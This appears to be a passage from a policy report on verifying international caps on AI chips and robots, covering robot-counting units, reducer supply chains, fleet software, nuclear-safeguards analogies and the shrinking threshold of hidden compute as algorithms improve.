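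IFR's robot statistics would be a poor check on a government that wanted to hide robots, because nobody visits the factories. Outsiders can't examine the company figures either, since IFR keeps them confidential and withholds any number based on fewer than four non-zero observations. A cap would also reverse companies' incentives, as it would for chip ratings. The industry now has some reason to look large, because IFR's invitation to humanoid makers suggests that its statistics will help them in marketing and in negotiations with investors.

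The figure for robots in operation is even less reliable. Japan's own association reports its number, but for other countries IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that every robot lasts exactly 12 years. A study from 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15 years, while Müller expects some cheap new robots to last less than five. A country that installs 100,000 robots a year would have 1.2 million in operation if they last 12 years, 1.5 million if they last 15 and 500,000 if they last five. Müller says that fully observing actual stocks is "not feasible" for the foreseeable future.

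Even the installation figures can count a robot in the wrong country, because IFR accepts shipment data in place of installation data and a reseller may export a robot without telling its maker. Old company records would still help inspectors work out how many robots existed when a treaty began, since suppliers made those records before a treaty gave them a reason to misreport. But inspectors would need the original records with serial numbers, which IFR doesn't publish.

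### Six candidate units

Plan A states its robot cap as a number of machines, at least in the passages reviewers have quoted. The other five units in the table are illustrations and do not come from a published proposal.

| Unit | What outsiders can measure | How a builder could lower the count and keep the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines (Plan A) | Robots and serial numbers at factories and sites | Put several arms on one machine |
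| Payload, the heaviest load a robot can carry | The load in a lifting test | Set a low limit in software, or split goods into lighter loads |
| Joints and actuator power | Number of joints, and the force and speed of their motors | Use lighter limbs, springs or fewer joints |
| Onboard computing | Chips inside the robot | Control the robot from a computer elsewhere |
| Hours of human work replaced | Only an estimate, from watching the work and reading the owner's records | Redesign the job so that no human worker is comparable |
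| Output of the factories served | Goods leaving the gate, and perhaps power use | Move the robots' stage of production to a supplier outside the count |

The number of machines is the easiest measure to check, but it rewards builders for making each machine do more. If a permit costs $200,000, as Plan A expects, a builder who puts four arms on one base instead of on four separate bases saves $600,000 in permits. Counting every arm would remove that saving, but it would not stop builders from making the arms stronger or faster, and a small arm would count as much toward the cap as a large one.

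Measuring capacity by total payload accounts for differences in robot size but overvalues heavy lifting. A hundred arms that each carry 5 kilograms have the same total payload as one arm that carries 500. The small arms could assemble electronics at a hundred workstations, while the large arm could work at only one.

Actuator power is the closest equivalent to total processing performance. An actuator is the motor, with its gears, that moves a joint, and its mechanical power is:

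power = torque × angular speed

A joint that produces a torque of 100 newton-metres while turning at 2 radians per second delivers 200 watts, so an arm with six such joints can deliver 1.2 kilowatts. Inspectors could bench-test a sample of each robot model at the hardware's maximum power, as they would with chips.

Power is a poor measure of dexterity because finger joints need few watts, so a skilled hand would hardly add to the total. Counting joints instead would give complex hands too much weight. Epoch AI reports that Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, while the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. The hand would count for far more than the gripper, even if better software let the gripper do much of the same work.

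Onboard computing power is a poor measure of robot capacity because much of a robot's computing can be done elsewhere. Suppose each of the 80 million robots allowed under Plan A's US cap carried a chip with a total processing performance of 1,000. Together the chips would equal about 5 million H100s, or 0.1% of the 5 billion H100-equivalents that the plan allows the US in the same year. Owners could therefore move nearly all of this work to data centres with little effect on the computing power available for other uses. A robot needs fast reactions to keep its balance, but a small onboard processor might be enough for that.

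Counting the hours of human work a robot replaces would come closest to measuring what governments care about, especially if they fear unemployment. A robot that works 20 hours a day at three times a person's speed replaces 60 hours of human work a day. But somebody has to choose which worker to compare it with, and choosing a slower one makes the robot count for more. Inspectors would also depend on the owner's records and would learn a great deal about how the factory works.

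Factory output is easier to observe, but it also depends on materials, customers and other machines, so a country could exceed its cap because sales were good. Both measures of use also have a serious gap, because an idle robot counts as zero. A government preparing to leave the agreement could store a million robots without adding to its total.

The best starting point is probably to limit the number of robot arms and mobile robots, grouped into a few classes, and to set a second limit on their total actuator power. Robots below a certain power, such as vacuum cleaners, could be exempt. The first limit would give inspectors physical objects to count, and the second would reduce what builders gain by concentrating strength in fewer machines. However, both limits apply only to hardware.

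### The same 10,000 arms with better software

Suppose a country has 10,000 arms, each of which completes 600 tasks a day. A person would need two minutes for each task, so each arm replaces 20 hours of human work a day. Their owner then installs software that doubles the number of tasks each arm can do in a day. The software might make the arms move faster, or let them do jobs they previously had to wait for.

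| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actuator power, at 1.2 kW per arm | 12 MW | 12 MW |
| Tasks per day | 6 million | 12 million |
| Hours of human work replaced per day | 200,000 | 400,000 |

If a software update doubled the capacity of 10,000 robot arms, the hardware count would stay the same, as would the arms' payload, joints and onboard chips. Factory output might double too, or rise by less if the rest of the production line couldn't keep up. The owner could update every arm in one night, without taking delivery of any new machines.

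The increase could be much larger for humanoids, because many of them do so little now. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were testing them in single or double digits per plant. Software that made these robots useful would raise their capacity from close to zero without changing the count.

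Better software also weakens a limit on growth in robot numbers. If each year a country quadruples its number of robots and software improvements double what each robot can do, then after three years it has 64 times as many robots but 512 times the capacity. To keep capacity growth at fourfold a year, the treaty could limit growth in the number of robots to a doubling each year.

This problem is smaller for chips because their peak speed is fixed at manufacture. A developer who already gets half of that speed can at most double the number of operations by using the chip better. A robot's motors also have a maximum power, but a humanoid can use a lot of power walking around without doing useful work.

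Compute caps also become less effective as algorithms improve. If a new method trained an equally capable model with half the operations, 10,000 H100s could train two such models in the time that one used to take, though their total processing performance would still be 158.4 million. The cap would still limit the number of operations, whereas a cap on the number of robot arms doesn't limit how many tasks they perform.

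A robot treaty could correct for software improvements by testing a sample of each class of robot on a standard set of jobs every year. If the robots had improved, the parties would issue fewer new permits. Existing robots would keep their values, as older chips would. The tests would have to use the best software available from any country, because an owner could otherwise submit robots running an old version and update them afterwards. The tests would still miss secret software. And if the cap allowed no growth, the parties would have no new permits to withhold, so after an update like the one in the example they would have to switch off half the arms or accept the extra capacity.

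## Monitoring robot production and robots in use

Inspectors checking a cap on AI chips can see most new chips at the final test benches of a few packaging plants, but robot production has no equivalent place. Almost nobody has published a method for verifying a limit on robot numbers. Even Harack, in a long report on AI verification, mentions a provably limited supply of robots only in a footnote, as a subject for future work. The useful evidence comes mainly from studies of the robot industry written for other purposes.

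### Why robots are harder to count than chips

Many more companies make robots than AI accelerators. Nvidia alone has over 80% of the accelerator market, whereas *RFI Response*, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, submitted to a US trade investigation, cites a list of 38 companies developing 47 humanoids. It also gives an estimate that ABB, Fanuc, Yaskawa and KUKA control 75% of the world market for industrial robots. Their share of the machines is probably lower now, because Understanding Robots' *Seven takeaways from the SCSP AI+ Robotics summit* reports that Chinese companies made most of the 354,000 industrial robots that China installed in 2025. The robots those companies made were about 30% or more of the world total, and KUKA is the only one of the four with a Chinese owner.

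Robot factories are also cheaper and quicker to build. A leading-edge chip factory costs more than $10 billion, and TSMC's first one in Arizona took from 2021 to the end of 2024 to reach volume production. There are few public figures for the cost of a large humanoid factory, but a car plant, the nearest comparison, might cost a few billion dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a well-funded company could open a robot factory in China in six to nine months, based partly on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries it would take two years or more.

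The factories need not be large. RoboFab, a plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics, covers 70,000 square feet and aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year, though it now makes only 150 to 500. Epoch AI assumes that such a plant could reach about 60% of the target. At that output per square foot, making a million humanoids a year would take 11 million square feet. A country could fit this into two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, or into about 160 buildings the size of RoboFab.

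The most advanced chip factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that nobody can quickly replace, because ASML ships only a few dozen a year. Robot assembly does not depend on any comparable machine. Epoch AI points out that even precision gears, the hardest part to obtain, need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without clean rooms. The best screws for robot joints require specialised grinding equipment, but manufacturers use similar equipment to make car and aircraft parts.

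Robot makers can also substitute parts more easily than AI chip designers can. An AI chip loses much of its performance if ordinary memory replaces its high-bandwidth memory. According to CSET, each robot company puts together its own bill of materials, often from off-the-shelf batteries, cameras and microcontrollers. Inspectors would have no standard list of parts to compare with a company's purchases.

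Far more existing factories could switch to making robots than to making AI chips. Ford converted a plant of 3 million square feet in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. At Epoch AI's figure for output per square foot, a plant of that size could make 270,000 humanoids a year, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of world production in 2025. Some robots hardly need a factory. Makers of small first-person-view drones started in workshops without conventional production lines, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they passed 2 million units a year.

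A robot factory looks like many other factories from above. Robots in use are also hard to detect from their electricity use. A humanoid draws a few hundred watts in normal motion, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At 300 watts each, a thousand humanoids would need 0.3 megawatts, compared with 1.3 megawatts for a thousand H100s in a data centre. The robots would probably also work in buildings that already used a lot of electricity.

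Once sold, robots are also more scattered than frontier AI chips, which mostly end up in data centres. Robots are used wherever there is work for them. Amazon says it has a million in its warehouses, and Epoch AI puts the price of an entry-level four-legged robot at about $1,600, which a small business or a hobbyist can afford. If the rules that *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends for chip buyers applied to robots, they would cover restaurants, farms and eventually homes.

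A count of robots used in production could be much less accurate than a chip count, because the threshold quantity, the smallest undeclared amount that would matter, is much larger. A thousand hidden H100s could reach the threshold for MIRI's training ban in 12 days, while a thousand hidden humanoids would amount to the workforce of one medium-sized factory. If the US had the 80 million robots that Plan A allows it in 2032, an error of 1% would be 800,000 machines, which is a lot of labour but probably not enough to change the balance of power. Armed robots would need a more accurate count, because several thousand of them could matter in a local conflict.

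### Civil and military robots

Different kinds of robot fall at different points on Vaynman and Volpe's two scales, distinguishability and integration. An outsider can easily tell a fixed factory arm from a weapon, but not an arm that welds cars from one that welds armoured vehicles. Industrial robots are also highly integrated, because carmakers, electronics companies and arms manufacturers all use them. Inspectors who wanted a complete count would have to enter weapons factories.

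Mobile robots are harder to classify. The same four-legged robot can inspect a pipeline or carry a rifle, as one did in a Chinese exercise with Cambodia in 2024. Humanoids are not yet deeply embedded in civil industry or the armed forces, and CSET thinks they make up less than 1% of the robot market by revenue. If they become as useful as their makers hope, they will move towards what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology is deeply embedded in both civil and military life and the two uses are hard to tell apart. They place drones there from 2006 onwards. An agreement on humanoids would be easier to verify if it started before they became that widespread.

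If a cap covered all robots, inspectors would not have to decide which ones are military, but they could still be denied access to some sites. For example, a state might declare 50,000 robots at bases that no foreigner may enter. Its rival would then have to accept the figure, estimate the number from intelligence, or treat those bases as a permanent gap in verification.

Harack and a large group of coauthors from Oxford and elsewhere find that detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled devices face severe political barriers in sensitive fields such as weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make rules for computations in data centres verifiable, though these are not verifiable today either.

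Each way of checking a weapon either reveals too much or proves too little. A state could open up a weapon to show that its AI can't fire it, or that its computer is too weak for full autonomy, but a rival could use almost any detail of the design to develop countermeasures. The state could instead show that an approved AI model is installed, but it could then change the model in the next software update. It could also keep logs of the weapon's behavior and let human reviewers examine them after a conflict. The rival would then have to wait for the evidence, and the reviewers would still learn about the state's operations.

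This finding is a good reason not to base a robot agreement on permitted behaviour, but it is only weak evidence against a cap on numbers. Harack deliberately chose weapons because they present the worst conflict between openness and security, and says the analysis probably leaves out methods that would be reasonable for civilian devices. The analysis also covers rules about the AI inside a device, not limits on how many devices exist, and robots can be counted without knowing which model they run.

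### Counting parts instead of robots

Instead of watching every robot factory, inspectors could count a part that every robot needs. This would work only if the part had few makers and few other uses, and if each robot contained a predictable number of these parts. The table's information on makers comes mostly from CSET, Chiam and colleagues, and Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The entries in the last column are judgements.

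| Part | Main makers | Other uses | Does a count limit the number of robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco and Sumitomo in Japan; Green Harmonic in China | Machine tools, medical and aerospace equipment | Roughly, while supply is tight |
| Servo motors | Nidec, Yaskawa, Bosch Rexroth and many others | Machine tools, packaging lines | Only loosely |
| Planetary roller screws | Rollvis and GSA in Switzerland, Ewellix in Sweden, Rexroth in Germany | Aircraft, machine tools | Only for designs that use them |
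| Rare-earth magnets | Mostly Chinese companies | Cars, wind turbines, loudspeakers | No |
| Batteries | CATL and other large makers | Cars, phones, power grids | No |
| Onboard AI chips | Nvidia, with TSMC as manufacturer, and others | Cars, drones, cameras | Only for robots that compute on board |

Reducers are the most useful of these. A reducer is a compact set of gears that converts an electric motor's fast rotation into slower rotation with more turning force. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, 2 million cycloidal (or RV) reducers and 12 million strain wave (or harmonic) reducers a year. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

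Supply has been concentrated but is becoming less so. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, says that Harmonic Drive Systems has held 80% of the international market for its type of gear. CSET gives the same figure, citing Cheung. Cheung also finds that Suzhou Green Harmonic now has about 26% of the Chinese market. Epoch AI expects world output of reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand for robots surged. In that case, the supply of reducers would limit robot production least during the surge, when governments would be most worried about it.

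Servo motors, which hold a joint at a precise position or speed, have too many makers and uses for inspectors to monitor robot production by tracking them. The number per robot also varies widely. CSET lists 20 to 30 or more actuators for a humanoid, six or seven motors for an industrial arm and two to four for a wheeled warehouse robot. Even if inspectors knew that 6 million motors had gone into robots, that could mean 200,000 humanoids, a million arms or 3 million warehouse robots.

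Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push and suit heavily loaded joints such as thighs. Japanese and European companies had about 90% of the Chinese market in 2022, according to Cheung, because the screws take dozens of machining steps. Epoch AI estimates that current output would be enough for 1.5 million humanoids a year, but says this is probably an underestimate because public data is scarce. Some designs use ordinary ball screws or no screws at all, so a shortage of roller screws would not necessarily stop production.

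China makes roughly 90% of the world's strongest rare-earth magnets, but robots use too few of them for total magnet sales to be a good measure of robot production. If a humanoid contains about 3 kilograms of magnets, a million humanoids would need 3,000 tonnes, or around 1% of world output. Magnet purchases could still provide evidence about individual companies. After China restricted exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said that China wanted assurances that the magnets for Tesla's humanoid would not go to military uses. A treaty could require similar declarations from every large buyer, although suppliers in China, one of the two rival states, would then hold much of the evidence.

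Tracking batteries would be even less informative. The world produces about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. A million humanoids with 2 kilowatt-hours each would use 0.1% of that, and most industrial arms have no battery.

Onboard chips look more promising because inspectors would already be at the factories that make them. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which Chiam and colleagues call the best robot computer available, is made with the same TSMC process as the company's Blackwell data-centre chips. However, a million such chips would take only about 10,000 wafers, too few to stand out in TSMC's wafer records. The Thor's total processing performance is about 4,000, so a chip register that copied the US exclusion for chips below 4,800 would omit it. Scher and colleagues' draft could cover it by accident, because about 64 robots with Thor chips at one site would exceed 16 H100-equivalents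 and become a covered cluster if inspectors treated the chips as AI chips.

### From reducers to robots: a worked example

Suppose a country makes 10 million reducers in a year, with no imports, exports or change in inventory. It also makes 500,000 industrial arms, which inspectors have already counted. Each arm has six joints and a reducer in every joint, so the arms use 3 million. The number of humanoids is then:

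humanoids = (reducers produced − reducers in arms − reducers used by other industries) ÷ reducers per humanoid

At first the inspectors know only that other industries take between 20% and 60% of production, and that a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. If other industries take 60%, 1 million reducers are left, enough for 25,000 humanoids with 40 each. If they take 20%, 5 million are left, enough for 250,000 humanoids with 20 each, which is ten times as many.

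| What inspectors know | Reducers left for humanoids | Reducers per humanoid | Possible number of humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates only | 1 to 5 million | 20 to 40 | 25,000 to 250,000 |
| Audits show that other industries took 35 to 45% | 2.5 to 3.5 million | 20 to 40 | 62,500 to 175,000 |
| Inspections also show an average of 28 per humanoid | 2.5 to 3.5 million | 28 | 89,000 to 125,000 |

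If the country declared 80,000 humanoids, only the last estimate would contradict it, and the declaration would be 9,000 to 45,000 machines short. The country might reply that its newest model has more dexterous hands and that its humanoids contain 35 reducers on average, in which case 80,000 of them would use 2.8 million, which fits the records. To check this, inspectors would have to open a sample of robots themselves, because the maker's specifications would come from the party they were checking.

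Even a wide range would show that a country declaring 80,000 could not have made a million humanoids with these reducers. But the calculation would not account for a secret reducer factory, an old stockpile or a design with fewer reducers. CSET says the lack of reliable supply-chain data makes it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robots and their components, so inspectors should expect to start with the first row of the table.

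### Checking factories, owners and software

Portal monitoring suits robot factories better than chip plants in one respect, because humanoid robots are too large to carry out in a suitcase. But monitoring every gate could take too many inspectors. If 160 small plants each had a resident team of 30, as the missile plant at Votkinsk did, the agreement would need 4,800 inspectors at a time, eight times the number in the earlier example of 20 chip-packaging plants. Inspectors should therefore use cameras and random visits at the smaller plants. They should also count arms and other large assemblies, regardless of where final assembly takes place, because robots can leave a factory in pieces.

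Each arm or mobile base could then receive a serial number and an entry in a register. The US already registers more than 280 million road vehicles, over three times Plan A's limit for robots in 2032, which suggests that a register of this size is feasible. Police can check cars' number plates on public roads, but most robots stay inside private buildings, so a robot register would depend more on makers reporting their sales and on inspections of large owners. Treaty drafters could exempt single robots in homes and small businesses, as long as makers still reported how many they had sold to these buyers.

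Company announcements are an unreliable guide to how many robots are in use. In 2011 Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies, said it planned to have a million robots in its factories by 2014. According to CSET, it had 40,000 by 2016, and outsiders often can't check such claims without visiting the factories.

Trade records have gaps too. An unnamed robotics executive told Semafor in March 2026 that humanoids did not yet have their own import code, so customs officers could not count them separately. Governments could easily add one. A harder problem is that trade between the two main parties may shrink. Understanding Robots reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made mobile robots unless the Department of Defense grants an exemption. If each country builds its own robots from its own parts, inspectors will have fewer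 foreign sales records to compare with its declarations.

Fleet software could show how robots are used after they are sold. Many owners of mobile robots use it to assign tasks and schedule charging, so it records which machines are active and for how long. If 9,000 robots contacted the maker's server for updates but their owner had registered only 8,000, inspectors would have a good reason to visit. The records would also reveal how busy a factory was. To limit what inspectors see, the owner could publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the records, and show the records only if inspectors had a specific question. Inspectors could detect any later change to the records because it would produce a different code. Harack discusses such commitments for weapons, where the objections are stronger than they would be for warehouse robots.

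Fleet software records cover only robots that connect to the software. An owner could run some machines offline, and many older factory arms have no fleet software. The records would be a useful check on honest companies and large commercial fleets, but they would not reliably reveal robots that a state is hiding.

#### Robots that depend on data centres

Some robots cannot work for long without a computer elsewhere, which would give a verifier another way to monitor them. Chiam and colleagues describe two-layer systems in which a large model plans the task a few times a second and a small one controls the motors hundreds of times a second. The small model has to stay on the robot, but the large one can run in a data centre. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a single H100 away from the robot, and Nvidia's DreamZero needs two GB200 chips to run in real time.

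In a test of the robot-control model DreamZero, Chiam and colleagues found that one Nvidia B300 chip could serve seven robots. Each answer from the model gave a robot instructions for the next 1.6 seconds, and the robot would stall if the next answer didn't arrive in time. A data centre that required authorisation could therefore stop such a fleet almost immediately, and its logs would show roughly how many robots it was serving. The test assumed that the server was close to the robots, and the researchers had not confirmed how well the robots would do their tasks with the faster settings used in the test.

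The server might also appear in the chip register. A standard server with eight B300s can serve 56 robots. It exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, the limit above which Scher and colleagues' draft would require monitoring. A smaller server for 20 robots could stay below that limit.

Control through data centres would fail for robots that do all their computing on board. The American company Figure already runs its Helix model entirely on the robot. Chiam and colleagues expect the largest developers to rely on data centres and smaller ones to start with onboard models, and they note that remote control is impossible where the network is poor. Conventional factory arms repeat programmed movements and need no large model. Armed forces also have good reason to avoid a link that an enemy could jam. This method would therefore work best for general-purpose commercial robots and worst for military ones.

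### Whether to cap compute alone

The case for leaving robots out, as MIRI's draft does, is mainly practical. Chips pass through fewer factories, have fewer substitutes and are concentrated in places that inspectors can visit. Robots also need better AI before they can do most manual work, so limiting compute might indirectly slow their development. In *Plan A*, a list of research questions, Larsen (2026), one of the plan's authors, includes "GPU Arms Control" among the alternatives worth working out in detail. Under this alternative, countries would limit only their stock or production of AI chips. He also says that a version of Plan A that restrained AI mainly by limiting compute would be more enforceable, but he is comparing it with limits on algorithms, so the claim doesn't directly address robots.

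However, robots may need too little compute for a compute cap to restrain them. If all 80 million robots that Plan A allows the US depended on DreamZero, they would need about 11.4 million B300s. Even if each B300 counted as four H100s, the total would be 46 million H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the 5 billion that the plan allows the US in the same year. MIRI's halt would indirectly restrain robots more, because developers could not train much larger models to control them, but developers could still improve small models within the limits.

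A compute-only agreement would also be lopsided. The US has about 75% of frontier AI compute, while China installs 59% of the world's new industrial robots and makes nearly all the humanoids. American negotiators could fairly object that the agreement would limit the US advantage and leave China's alone. Adding a robot cap would correct this, but China might refuse the cap because it would limit China's own advantage.

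On present evidence, the parties should cap compute first and require declarations of robots without yet limiting them. Each country would report its production of arms, mobile robots and reducers every year, and inspectors would practise at the largest factories. The number of humanoids is still in the tens of thousands, so a register that started now would miss few of them. If the parties waited until factories were making millions a year, inspectors would have to trace the robots already sold, as they would with chips sold before an agreement, but across many more sellers and owners.

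## Keeping verification accurate as production grows

A percentage error that is acceptable when an agreement starts may be too large a few years later, when there are more chips to count. If inspectors always miss 1.5% of the chips, they miss 300,000 out of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the start of 2026, and 3 million out of 200 million. The larger number is worse if the danger depends on how many chips are missed, but not necessarily if it depends on their share of the total. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on a danger that depends on the amount missed.

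### Nuclear accounting at large plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civil nuclear plants to weapons. Its threshold, called a significant quantity, is roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. According to *Unsafeguardable*, a critical study of nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much freshly separated plutonium within one month. But the IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium oxide into bomb components in one to three weeks, so inspectors could detect a loss on time and still be too late to stop the components from being made.

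Plants that handle large amounts of loose material are the hardest to check. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, which inspectors then have to measure in liquids, powders and waste. The plant at Rokkasho in Japan was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% uncertainty in that amount is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

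Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, returned to a critique of such plants that Marvin Miller of MIT had published in 1990. Miller used a formula that the IAEA then applied:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × throughput between inventories

The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645 standard errors. Inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors so that random errors trigger it only 5% of the time. A real loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, Miller calculated that inspectors at Rokkasho could reliably detect only losses above 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. At a plant a hundredth of the size, equally accurate instruments could reliably detect a loss of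 about 2.5 kilograms.

One remedy is to take inventory more often. In a worked example based on Miller's figures, monthly inventories would reduce the smallest detectable loss in any one month to about 20 kilograms. But someone who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would have a significant quantity after a year while staying far below that limit. If the errors in the twelve monthly balances were independent, they would partly cancel when the balances were added up, and inspectors could detect a yearly loss as small as about 71 kilograms. But if the same badly calibrated instrument caused the error every month, the smallest detectable yearly loss would still be 246 kilograms.

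The IAEA also makes checks between inventories, runs some detectors without an inspector present, and asks for a plant's design before it opens. Plant operators have added near-real-time accounting, which updates the balance while the plant runs. Lyman doubts that this works as well as its supporters claim. In 2001, officials from the British company BNFL and the European inspectorate Euratom described such a system at the Thorp reprocessing plant as fully operational. A pipe there later leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The company's accountants did find the first sign of the loss, before any safety alarm.

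Discrepancies can also last for years because the operator resists the work needed to explain them. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994, 69 kilograms were unaccounted for. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder in place, but its 15% uncertainty amounted to more than a significant quantity of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator agreed only after a campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up took until late 1996 and cost $100 million.

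According to NPPP (2016), a nuclear non-proliferation project at the University of Texas, governments have left known improvements unused for decades because of industry opposition to intrusive inspections, concerns about sovereignty, and cost. An agreement on chips would face all three.

### A threshold quantity for chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects. The IAEA distinguishes items that inspectors can identify individually from bulk material, such as liquids and powders, which can only be measured to within a margin of error. Inspectors can count the chips in a 72-chip rack exactly. A register of 20 million chips could in principle be exact too, and growth in the stock would not make it less so.

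Inspectors still have to estimate the opening stock, factory yields and the number of chips with unknown owners, and errors in these estimates grow in proportion to the quantities. If inspectors fail to find 1.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 300,000 could form 300 clusters of 1,000. Even one such cluster would be a serious failure under MIRI's proposed halt.

The threshold quantity for a limit on training can be calculated as follows:

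threshold quantity = operations needed ÷ (operations per chip per day × days until inspectors intervene)

An H100 working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so one chip would take about 11,700 days to reach the ban at 10²⁴. If inspectors need 12 days to find and stop a hidden cluster, the threshold quantity is about 1,000 chips. It falls to 390 if they need a month and 32 if they need a year, so slower inspectors need a more accurate count. They also get no extra time from a conversion step, since a stolen chip works as soon as somebody plugs it in.

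### How many chips to check

An exact register is useful only if the chips in it are really there, and inspectors can't test every chip by hand. The number they need to test is approximately:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here *N* is the number of chips in the register, *d* is the number removed or replaced with fakes, and *b* is the chance of missing all of them that the parties will accept. If *b* is 5%, inspectors have to check about 3% of the stock to find at least one of 100 diverted chips, which means about 295 checks among 10,000 chips and 295,000 among 10 million.

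If the amount of diversion inspectors must detect grows in proportion to the stock, however, the number of checks hardly grows. To detect the diversion of 1% of the chips, inspectors need about 300 checks whether there are 10,000 chips or 10 million. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as informative for a large country as for a city. Under an agreement that tolerated a 1% loss, inspectors could therefore keep using a small random sample as the stock grew.

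Even 295,000 checks may be feasible. At ten minutes each, they would take 49,000 hours, about a year's work for 28 inspectors. The IAEA doesn't always aim for 95% confidence. Its glossary gives an example in which inspectors have a 50% chance of finding fuel items with most of their material missing. A 50% chance of detection for the 10 million chips would require only 69,000 checks, but a government that feared superintelligence would be unlikely to accept that chance.

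The formula assumes that inspectors can pick any chip in the country, which they can't do under a quota of site visits. It also assumes that checking a fake always exposes it. If inspectors only read serial numbers and recognise half of the fakes they check, they need twice as many checks.

### When the threshold falls

The threshold can fall while the stock of chips grows. If the number of chips doubles in a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third, the tolerable undeclared share falls to a sixth of what it was. In the worked example below, both trends continue for three years, all chips are H100s, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of one threshold quantity.

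| Year | Chips in the register | Threshold quantity | Tolerable loss per million chips | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 million | 1,000 | 50 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 40 million | 333 | 8.3 | 358,000 |
| 2 | 80 million | 111 | 1.4 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 160 million | 37 | 0.23 | 12.4 million |

If each check took ten minutes, the number of inspectors needed would rise from about six to about 1,200. Undeclared clusters would also become harder to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that leading machines performed 1.34 times as much computation per watt each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the power needed for the same dangerous project would fall to about a quarter of the previous year's level. A project that initially needed 1.3 megawatts would need about 20 kilowatts after three years, roughly what a restaurant kitchen might use.

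The limit on small clusters would also have to fall. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a treaty meant to keep unmonitored owners two years away from a dangerous model would have to lower its limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 after three years. Two gaming cards just below the threshold for US controls would reach that limit. Enforcing the agreement would then involve searching homes, which the limit of 16 was meant to avoid.

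#### How fast algorithms improve

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Its 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement a year. After five years, the compute needed would have fallen about 4,100-fold at the fast end of that range and about 20-fold at the slow end. Negotiators who fixed a threshold for five years would therefore not know even roughly how strict it would be by the end.

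The average may also be wrong for the small clusters that a verifier worries about. Researchers at MIT led by Hans Gundlach reported in 2025 that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help more at larger scale, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a hidden cluster of a thousand chips would gain less from new methods than a large data centre. But this evidence is about past methods, and a single discovery that worked well on small clusters could make the threshold fall suddenly.

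Governments could try to slow the discoveries that reduce hardware requirements. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that cheap measures could slow the fall in these requirements, but that stopping it could take authoritarian-seeming interventions or a general economic slowdown. Plan A limits algorithmic progress and lets compute grow, although it also makes AI research public. According to another commenter under the announcement, the plan's co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowing must come from regulation rather than this transparency. MIRI's draft bans research that would lead to such discoveries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that countries outside the agreement could continue this research and so shrink the cluster needed for dangerous work. It expects, however, that a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

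### More factories than inspectors

Growth in production can add sites as well as chips. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, warned that the IAEA would face new risks if nuclear plants spread to more places, including less stable ones. He thought money and technology would not be enough without more predictable enforcement by the UN Security Council. A chip agreement would face similar problems if packaging plants, now concentrated in a few places, opened in dozens of countries.

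Inspectorates also take time to hire and train people. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic of Plan A argues that an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. Suppose output quadruples each year because companies build more plants of the same size. An agreement that starts with 20 plants and 600 inspectors would have 1,280 plants after three years, but only 4,800 inspectors if their number doubled annually. The average number of inspectors per plant would fall from 30 to fewer than four.

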